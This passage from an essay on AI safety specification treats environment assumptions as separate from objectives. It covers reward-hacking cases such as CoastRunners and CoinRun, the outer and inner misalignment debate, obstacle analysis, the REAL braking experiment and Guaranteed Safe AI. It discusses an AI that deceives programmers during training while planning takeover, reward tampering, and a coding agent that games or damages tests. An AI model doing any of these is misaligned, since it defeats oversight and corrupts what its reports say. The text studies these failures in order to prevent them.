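| Lego block | The red block cannot rest upside down | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
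| Misweighting, emissions underestimated | A unit of acceleration emits one gram of carbon | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Misweighting, priorities misjudged | The planner minds carbon as little as the weight implies | Fail | Pass | Only by changing what she wants | Yes |
| CoinRun | An agent that always finds the coin at the end in training will learn to seek the coin | Pass | Fail | Pass | Not in the original training levels |
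| Means treated as ends | The agent cannot stay at the instrumental goal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |

The classification of CoastRunners is only probable because nobody seems to have tried the repair, and a boat might still stop short of the finish after hitting the last target.

Misweighting needs two rows because the traffic planner's weight on acceleration combines a fact with a preference. Suppose each unit of acceleration emits two grams of carbon, and she minds each gram as much as half a minute of travel. The correct weight is 1. If she thinks a unit emits only one gram, she will write 0.5, and the agent will choose the 20-minute plan with 10 units of acceleration over the 24-minute plan with 4. If a unit did emit one gram, this would be the right choice, because by her own standards the penalties would be 25 for the first plan and 26 for the second.

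Cleaner cars would also help if she knew the emissions but misjudged how much she minds carbon. But then her only mistake would be about a preference, and she couldn't describe it without mentioning what she wants. To find out which mistake she made, someone would have to ask her how she arrived at the weight.

The CoinRun assumption is about what training will produce, so it fails the inspection test and belongs in L. One could instead assume that "the coin is always at the end of the level", which passes all three tests, but this repair works by excluding every level in which the agent went wrong.

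When an agent treats means as ends, the general conditions behind the failure involve the objective as well as the environment. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment dangerous in this way. It has states with a high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and it has states with a high value that the agent can visit often but that give a reward well below average. Both properties refer to the true reward, so nobody can check for them without knowing what people want. The conditions can be more specific in a particular environment. In the three-state example, the mistaken proxy would do no harm if the agent could not stay at the instrumental goal, because always moving would earn more than waiting in the common state.

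Marklund and colleagues put CoastRunners in this category too, because the game rewarded hitting targets as an end in itself when it was only a means to finishing the race. They also mention a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle received a reward for moving closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances. We could say its designers assumed that an agent that kept moving closer to the goal would reach it, or that they should have deducted points for moving away.

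### When either repair would work

In CoastRunners, the Lego block and the three-state example, the objective doesn't fit the environment, and changing either could fix the problem. So even if a different environment would fix it, that doesn't show that the assumption about the environment was at fault. The tests show that the false-assumption reading has some content, but not that it is the best reading.

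Designers who can change either the objective or the environment can choose a repair without first agreeing on the cause. The choice depends partly on how much of the environment they control. The makers of a racing game can stop targets from coming back, and the programmers of a simulator can make a block roll upright. But nobody can keep water off every runway, and a physical robot that stacks blocks will have to work with blocks that turn over.

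The range of failures that a repair prevents also matters. Keeping the targets down removes the reason to circle in the lagoon but leaves other ways to score without racing. A reward for finishing removes them all, but an agent may then have to finish a race by luck before it learns anything.

Some failures allow much less choice. The software on the aircraft at Warsaw received only sensor signals, so no specification could have referred directly to whether the aircraft was on the runway. If people judge a robot hand from a single video, the reward can only reflect what the video shows. In both cases, the designers have to assume some connection between the signal and the world. At the other extreme, a planner who has misjudged her own priorities has nothing in the environment to correct.

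Blame raises different questions, such as what people could reasonably have been expected to know and whose job it was to check. Excusing the designers of the Lego task as misinformed about blocks would be odd. For Anthropic's security tests, it makes sense to ask whether Anthropic or Irregular should have checked for internet access, and the answer does not depend on what else might have prevented the incidents.

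### Outer and inner misalignment

AI researchers commonly sort failures by cause into outer misalignment, where the reward fails to capture what people want, and inner misalignment, where the reward is fine but the trained policy does not try to do what people want. These are roughly problems with r and L respectively, and there is no separate category for a false W.

Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, has argued that people apply these terms inconsistently. He described two scenarios to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, developers train an AI to write changes to a program, rewarding it when human programmers judge a change useful and accept it. The programmers judge correctly throughout training. Once deployed, the AI forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. The second scenario is the same, except that the AI had noticed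 it was in training and wrote useful code to deceive the programmers, while already planning to take over the world.

A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the version with deception inner misalignment. But the second version only adds information to the first, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first should be either inner misalignment or ambiguous. The survey was small and informal, and Shah notes that people quickly changed their minds when they discussed it further.

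Shah attributes part of the problem to missing rewards. In these scenarios, the reward could be for code that a programmer judges useful, or for whatever makes a programmer click "accept". Both fit everything that happened in training, but they would assign different rewards to the forced clicks. To classify the failure, we have to decide what reward people would have given in a situation that never arose. Shah makes an exception for CoastRunners and CoinRun, where a program computes the reward and the answer is fairly clear. For other failures, he recommends dropping the classification and using the distinction, if at all, to organize a plan in which we first provide good feedback and then look for new situations where the system behaves badly.

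Some of the replies defended the researchers. One person had considered the shorter scenario ambiguous but more likely to be outer misalignment, and revising that guess after learning about the deception is consistent. Another said both scenarios were inner misalignment, because the AI was never rewarded in training for doing something its programmers did not want. A third questioned whether hypothetical rewards matter. Even if we could find out what reward people would have given, that reward did not influence the trained model, so it cannot have caused the failure.

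Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) describes three ways to draw the distinction, plus an intermediate version, and they do not all classify failures by the same criterion.

Ngo's first framing is based only on behaviour. It applies when a policy in a new environment competently does something undesirable. The failure is outer misalignment if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high reward, as in CoastRunners, and inner misalignment if it would give it a low one, as in CoinRun. But the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields grow back also earned a high reward, so a false assumption about shields would count as outer misalignment, just like a badly chosen objective. He adds that the framing becomes unclear when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it.

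The intermediate version attributes a failure to the training rewards or to the learner's inductive biases, depending on how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent it. This is a repair test for the reward, and its result depends on what else we allow to change. In the original CoinRun levels, it is hard to see what other rewards would have taught the agent to prefer the coin to the end of the level. If developers may also change the levels, they can largely prevent the failure by sometimes moving the coin. Ngo acknowledges that his standard will change as techniques improve. If developers could base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its actions, they could prevent more failures by changing the reward, so more failures would count as outer.

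In Ngo's second framing, misalignment is a property of the goals inside a network. He defines these goals as internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of how good those outcomes are. Misaligned goals count as outer misalignment to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented them. Classifying failures this way requires finding the goals, which may be difficult even in a simple game like CoinRun, where two components of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

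The third framing, which Ngo calls fairly speculative, applies to systems that keep learning while in use. If better feedback could quickly have changed the system's goals, the failure is outer. If the goals resist correction, we have to look for the cause earlier in training. The same bad goal could therefore fall into different categories depending on how quickly the system learns and how much time people have before it does serious harm. Ngo puts reward tampering in a separate category because neither "outer" nor "inner" seems quite right for it.

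One commenter on Ngo's post asked what "competent" means, since he applies it both to policies that earn a low reward and to policies that do undesirable things. Another pointed out that every policy is optimal for some reward function, so we can describe even aimless behaviour as the skilled pursuit of a strange goal. This is the redescription objection applied to the claim that a system learned the wrong goal. The commenter suggested a solution similar to the tests above, which is to call a policy competent only if it does well by a reward function that people would find reasonable, or if it behaves in ways that are useful for many different goals, such as staying alive in a game.

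### Who decides what the environment includes?

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* describes a system trained to answer questions, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for incorrect ones. The system kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. A penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this, which suggests that the reward was wrong. But it seems unreasonable to expect a reward for answering questions to include a penalty for kidnapping. The post proposes deciding in advance what the reward and the training process are each responsible for.

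The people running the system could also ensure that its environment gives it no means of reaching anyone. The design would then rely on the assumption that people ask whatever questions they like. A comment on the post makes the related point that a reward only has to work for a particular AI with its actual abilities. For example, a system that cannot kidnap anyone does not need a penalty for kidnapping.

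Jackson's environment includes the place where people judge a machine's effects, so deciding where the environment ends already requires some idea of which effects matter. Deciding whether anything has gone wrong requires this too. AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol surprised Go experts, and everyone regards it as a success. Krakovna and colleagues, who give this example, know of no objective way to separate welcome surprises like this from unwelcome ones like the flipped block.

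This weakens the claim that W can be entirely free of what people want, but what they want affects only which statements matter, not which are true. When the city speeds up its highways by pushing congestion onto local streets, "Highway traffic does not affect local streets" is false whatever anyone wants. If the council cares only about the highways, the scheme succeeds and the statement doesn't matter. If it also cares about the people who live on the local streets, the same traffic makes the scheme a failure, and the false statement explains why.

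## What specification practice looks like when assumptions are written separately

Machine-learning developers usually describe a task through its objective. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what designers want), the design specification (the proxy they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). This scheme has no separate place for facts about the environment. One of their examples is a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, and after several months engineers found that it gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases like "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner explain this as a gap between the proxy (résumés like those of past hires) and the goal (strong candidates). A team that listed its environment assumptions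 separately might also have written "Amazon has hired equally qualified men and women at the same rate", which it could have checked against the company's records before training began.

A list of assumptions is useful only if people can find the false ones and decide what to do about them. Requirements engineers and researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check systems, have developed several ways to do this.

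### Obstacle analysis

First drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal, as van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, point out, because people and devices do not always behave as designers expect. Their remedy, obstacle analysis, is to look for as many ways as possible in which each goal or assumption could fail. An obstacle O obstructs a goal G if two conditions hold:

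{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

Dom ⊭ ¬O

Dom is what the engineers know about the environment, and ¬ means "not". The symbol ⊨ means "entails", like ⊢ in Jackson's relation, and ⊭ means "does not entail". The obstacle would therefore defeat the goal, and nothing the engineers know rules it out.

Their main example is a nuclear power plant with a safety-injection system, which switches on when the pressure of the cooling water falls below a set level. Low pressure usually means that the plant is losing coolant, but it also occurs when the plant is starting up or cooling down normally. An operator can therefore press a button to block the injection. The design relies on this assumption:

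W: The operator presses the block button only when the plant is entering a normal start-up or cool-down.

The obstacle is the negation of W, that the operator presses the button at some other time. Van Lamsweerde and Letier resolve it with another fact about the plant, that the pressure never exceeds a level called "Permit" during a normal start-up or cool-down. Pressing the button at a higher pressure must be a mistake, so the software can ignore it. The operator might also forget to press the reset button afterwards, so the software switches the protection back on when the pressure rises above Permit. The new design relies less on the operator, but pressing the button by mistake at a lower pressure would still block the injection.

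Engineers could instead give the job to someone else, prevent the obstacle, weaken the goal, or limit the damage. They can also leave the obstacle in place and monitor for it while the system runs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend choosing by likelihood, severity and cost, then repeating the analysis, because a new design can have new obstacles.

In the classroom version of the Warsaw landing, negating W1 gives "the aircraft is moving on the runway but its wheels are not turning", which a pilot might well recognize as aquaplaning. But someone has to write W1 down before anyone can negate it. Some formal techniques start from the negation of a goal and work backwards through the known facts to find what could cause it, but they can be complete only relative to the facts that the engineers have supplied. If nobody had recorded that Protoss shields regenerate, these techniques would not have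 revealed the problem with rewarding damage in StarCraft.

### The REAL framework

With a learned system, engineers cannot read the program to find out which pedestrians it will miss. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore start from observed failures and work back to the assumptions. Their framework is called REAL, for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail". It uses Jackson's relation in the form D, S ⊨ R, with D in place of W. S covers the training data, the learned model and any conventional software around it. The process has six steps:

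1. Stakeholders and engineers write down R and D, and the engineers build a first version of S.
2. They describe the environment with a set of parameters θ, such as a pedestrian's size and the weather. Each choice of values gives one concrete situation, D(θ). A formal grammar lists the combinations of people, conditions and behaviour that a scenario may contain.
3. They search for situations in which the system violates a requirement. Bennaceur and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm, which generates scenarios, runs them in a simulator and builds new ones from those that caused failures.
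4. They separate valid failures from spurious ones. A failure is valid if the situation is physically plausible and within the intended conditions of use. Otherwise it is spurious, and they do not use it to revise the requirements.
5. They group the valid failures and look for an obstacle behind each group, meaning a condition that was present in those situations and prevents R.
6. They revise S, R or D and search again.

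The choice in the last step depends on what the engineers think was wrong. If a car fails to brake for children, they can change S by training its detector on more pictures of children. They can change R by promising only that the car will slow down when it is unsure what it sees. Or they can change D by stating that the car will operate only where there are no children. Any of these changes could make the relation true again, but children would be safer only if the car detected them better or actually stayed away from them.

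REAL gives no formula for this decision. Automated tools can group similar failures, but people have to judge which failures are acceptable. The process is not guaranteed to end, since a repair can cause new failures.

### The braking experiment

Bennaceur and colleagues tried the framework on a simulated car with two components. A neural network called YOLOv5s looked for pedestrians in camera images, and a conventional controller braked when the network was confident enough that it had found one. The network had learned from COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. They ran five experiments:

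| What varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and location (25 runs) | The network detected both adults and children unreliably |
| Adult or child | It consistently missed children and was steadier with adults |
| Distance and direction of crossing (15 runs per combination) | Failures occurred at short distances, including one involving an adult |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing (15 runs for adults, 15 for children) | Children remained a problem, and the car braked late for at least one brightly dressed adult |
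| 50 percent fog (5 runs for adults, 5 for children) | It missed every child and sometimes detected adults late |

They traced the failures to three obstacles: pedestrians who look small in the image, pedestrians who do not stand out from the background, and poor visibility. They then tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detection network | A standard accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
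| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | In scenarios that had always ended in a collision, the rate fell to zero in normal weather. Successful braking in fog rose from 0 to 100 percent |
| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5 percent, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Gentle braking from 30 percent confidence and full braking above 85 percent | Collisions with children fell from 100 to 8 percent (2 of 25 runs), and the car always stopped for adults in bright clothing |
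| Written limits on visibility, detection time and confidence | No collision rate, because this changes R and D instead of the car |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger network's late braking to its slower processing, since it took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. That explanation is doubtful unless the delays added up over many images, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

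The graded braking shows how a system can assume less. The original controller needed the network to detect every pedestrian with high confidence, while the new one started slowing the car on a low-confidence detection. But this also makes the car brake for things that are not pedestrians, and smooth driving was one of the original goals. An earlier change to the network and its thresholds had already increased unnecessary braking.

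### Operational design domains

An automated vehicle's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to operate, which may specify types of road, weather, lighting and traffic. An ODD is a written D, and REAL uses it to decide whether a failure is valid. Bennaceur and colleagues counted 50 percent fog as part of the domain because a real car could plausibly encounter it. They treated failures in extreme fog as a sign that they had not stated the domain's limits clearly enough.

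An ODD is more useful if the vehicle can detect when it is about to leave that domain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving system with monitors that check its assumptions during the journey and switch to a backup before those assumptions fail. The backup relies on weaker assumptions and has fewer requirements to meet. For example, the main system might have to reach the destination safely, on the assumption that it can see 100 metres ahead. The backup might only have to stop without hitting anything, assuming only that the brakes work and that nearby obstacles are detectable.

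A monitor relies on assumptions too, as did the reverser logic at Warsaw, which in effect monitored whether the aircraft was on the ground.

Some assumptions also become false too gradually for a vehicle to detect. As Dalrymple and colleagues observe, if a vehicle drives a million miles safely, we can infer a low failure rate only for similar conditions. Other drivers might become more aggressive around automated vehicles as they get used to sharing the road with them. The roads and the weather would be the same, but the safety record would no longer apply. Someone has to check the original assumptions about other drivers against new data from time to time.

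### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this separation to AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk systems to provide three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
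- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not

The world model corresponds to W. The safety specification concerns effects in the world, so it corresponds to R rather than to Jackson's S. The verifier checks whether R follows from W and the system's behaviour.

The proposal needs no learner assumption L, because the verifier examines the system that training actually produced. Developers of the CoinRun agent would have to prove that it reaches the coin in every level the world model allows, rather than assume that it had learned to seek the coin. The agent that ran past the coin would fail verification. Such proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, but Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI tools will do much of the work.

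"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. At level 0 there is no world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design, as in most of the failures in earlier sections. At level 1, the world model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, it is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, and at level 4, it has been proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verification ranges from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

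The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then we should expect it to be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of error, the chance of completing a thousand steps without an error is about 37 percent. With an error rate of one in a hundred thousand, the chance of completing them all rises to about 99 percent. Even a correct proof can therefore provide little assurance over a long period.

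A good world model also does not protect against a bad specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy for "harm" may stop tracking harm once a system optimizes for it. To reduce the pressure on the proxy, they require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, whereas an agent that maximizes a score without limit can always gain by raising it further. But if the specification leaves out something people care about, the verifier will approve systems that damage it.

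### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique, starts from the point that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification ruled out failures from certain internal bugs, but it did not cover the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80 percent.

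He also argues that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model. He thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

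One commenter on the critique objects that some of the proposals are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Proving this doesn't require simulating a body. However, the guarantee covers only those pathogens, so the designers would be assuming that nothing else the machine can make is dangerous.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers still have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would prefer that they spend their time listing threats directly.

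*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be true without being precise. A model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is correct, engineers can use it in a proof without knowing the exact temperature or measuring every starting condition. In case the model is wrong, the paper recommends monitors and a backup system like those for vehicles.

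This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for complete simulations, but vague models limit what engineers can prove. A model in which a pedestrian might appear anywhere at any moment is cautious, but engineers could use it to prove a car safe only if the car never moved. To prove a useful car safe, they have to rule out some possibilities, and they may be wrong about those.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not follow, because a plan can succeed by anticipating the few things that affect its outcome, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. Even if a system predicts the world well, people might not be able to extract a model from it that they could check.

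Their other reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and it partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, since moving an assumption from the training data to a document lets other people challenge it. But his list of threats would also make assumptions explicit, without any proofs. The case for adding a verifier depends on how often people would otherwise draw wrong conclusions from true assumptions.

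### The work in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

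In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, the current director, Ammann, reports that the £18 million set aside for that work has gone into tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, with power grids, medical devices and other physical systems to follow as the tools improve. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

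ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build software components with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each component, which may reveal assumptions that its builders did not state. This focus on software moves away from the hardest world models, at least for now, because it is easier to state what a program does than how a virus affects a body.

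Ammann expects people's work to change as AI takes over more of the proving. Once a small, trusted program can check the proofs, mistakes can remain mainly in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases in documents that AI systems helped write.

### A coding agent rewarded for passing tests

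The same separation can be useful without proofs. In a hypothetical example, a software company trains a coding agent on tasks from its customers' projects. One task is to write the code that calculates refunds for an online shop. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

The requirement is about customers, so it mentions neither code nor tests:

R: Every customer who cancels an order receives the amount that the shop's refund policy promises.

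To get from "the program passed the tests" to R, the company relies on several assumptions about the environment. Each needs a check and someone who is responsible for acting if the check fails:

| Environment assumption | Check | Who acts if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Each test expects the refund that the policy gives | Someone who knows the policy works out a sample of the answers by hand | The test author corrects the tests, and the training team discards rewards that depended on them |
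| The agent cannot read the tests or change how the computer scores them | Security engineers try to do both with the agent's permissions | The engineers stop the training run and close the gap |
| The tests include every kind of order that customers place | An analyst compares the tests with recent orders, including discounts, currencies and part-deliveries | The test author adds the missing kinds, and shop staff handle those refunds by hand until the program passes |
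| The shop's records show what each customer paid and when they cancelled | An accountant compares a sample of records with bank statements and emails | The shop pauses automatic refunds and repairs the records |

The company also makes a learner assumption, that an agent rewarded for passing tests will write programs that follow the policy rather than merely recognize the test orders. Nobody can check this before training. Afterwards, the training team can compare the agent's results on the tests used to reward it with its results on new tests. If the agent does much worse on the new tests, the team has to change the training or the reward.

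The number of new tests needed depends on how small an error rate they must catch. If a program gives the wrong refund for a proportion p of orders, the probability that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that is wrong for 1 percent of orders would pass 20 tests about 82 percent of the time, and 300 tests about 5 percent of the time. These figures depend on two assumptions, that the test orders resemble real ones and that the agent cannot keep resubmitting its program and use the results to work out what the hidden tests contain.

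The table helps diagnose failures. For example, the shop may have changed its policy last month while one test still expects the old refund. A correct program now fails, and a program with a special exception for that test passes. The worse program gets the reward because the assumption about the tests is false, so the test needs correcting. Telling the agent not to exploit bad tests might help, but the correct program would still get no reward.

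In another case, the refunds are all correct, but the program writes customers' card numbers to a public log file. This can happen even when every assumption in the table is true. The company never wrote down that card numbers should stay private, so it needs to add that requirement rather than look for a false assumption about the shop.

The checks should not give the agent a way to avoid bad results. If the company gave full reward whenever it found a fault in the tests, the agent could benefit from damaging the tests. This is the same loophole as in reactive synthesis. Cancelling the result is safer, but an agent that expected to fail might still prefer a cancelled result to a reward of 0. The agent should therefore not be able to influence the checks that people use to cancel results.

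The company could also ask for a proof. Dalrymple points out that this feedback is harder to exploit, because the agent has to show that its program is correct in all cases, not only the tested ones. The company would no longer have to assume that the tests include every kind of order. But someone would have to translate the refund policy into a formal specification. The company would then rely on that translation being right, and the records could still be wrong.

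Translating an existing program into another language, one of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, avoids some of this work. The old program can serve as most of the specification, since the new one should do the same thing. The world model then consists of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. But if the old program calculates some refunds wrongly, a perfect translation will too.

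### Unwritten assumptions and failures out of scope

Every method described here works on what people have already thought of. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that REAL searches only the parameters, grammar and limits that engineers have made explicit, so they do not claim that it finds all possible failures. The search cannot test what happens when a dog runs into the road or a pedestrian falls over until someone adds those events to the scenario description. It may reveal an unexpected combination of listed conditions, and a strange failure may lead engineers to think of a new condition.

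Asking designers about individual states, as Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm does, can uncover some of what they failed to mention, but choosing the questions also requires a model. Outsiders can help because they make different assumptions, which is one reason to have a separate team attack a component, or to ask pilots about a runway and accountants about refunds.

Manufacturers can also use written assumptions as an excuse. After a collision in fog, a manufacturer could say that fog was never part of the vehicle's ODD. REAL makes this easier by setting aside spurious failures and by allowing engineers to restore D, S ⊨ R by narrowing D. At the extreme, they could exclude every situation in which the system has failed. The relation would then hold for all known cases, but the car would be no safer.

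Some exclusions are reasonable, since no car can be safe in every condition. One way to identify them is to ask what keeps the car out of the excluded situations. If the car measures visibility and won't drive in thick fog, the exclusion is a requirement that engineers can test, whereas an exclusion stated only in the manual relies on drivers to read and obey it. The company could also publish how much ordinary driving falls outside the limits, so that people can distinguish an exclusion that covers one foggy morning a year from one that covers every street with children.

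Writing assumptions down takes time, especially when each repair requires another round of analysis. It can also give people unjustified confidence. Anthropic's security tests suggest that writing down an assumption nobody checks can be worse than not writing it down.

### Does separation reduce failures?

The braking experiment is the most direct evidence, but it is weak. The repairs that worked prevented many collisions, but they were further training and more cautious braking, both ordinary techniques. A team without REAL could also have noticed that the car hit children and trained the detector on more pictures of them. Bennaceur and colleagues say that their results do not separate the effect of the framework from that of the repairs.

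The researchers did not compare REAL with any other approach. No real stakeholders took part, so the experiment does not show whether people would agree on which failures are acceptable or use the exclusions honestly. The researchers grouped the failures mostly by hand and ran the whole experiment in a simulator with one learned component.

Formally verified software has a better record. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Those components had explicit assumptions and specifications, but also proofs and very careful engineering. Their success shows that the combination can work for conventional software, but not how much the separate list of assumptions contributed.

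Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas modern failure rates are below 0.4 percent per decade. They attribute the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering, though better materials and inspections presumably helped as well. The analogy is limited because an AI system, unlike a bridge, can search for conditions that its designers overlooked.

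Van Lamsweerde and Letier cite earlier work which found that inadequate assumptions about the environment cause many errors in requirements. This is indirect evidence that the problem is worth addressing, but it does not show that people will find false assumptions by writing them down.

In a convincing test, several teams would get the same task and budget for training and testing. Half would write only an objective, and the other half would also list their environment assumptions, with a check for each. Researchers would then count failures in situations that neither group had seen, including any that a team had declared out of scope. Bennaceur and colleagues call for something similar, with repeated runs, fixed test budgets and common safety measures. None of the work described here includes such a comparison for systems trained by reinforcement learning.
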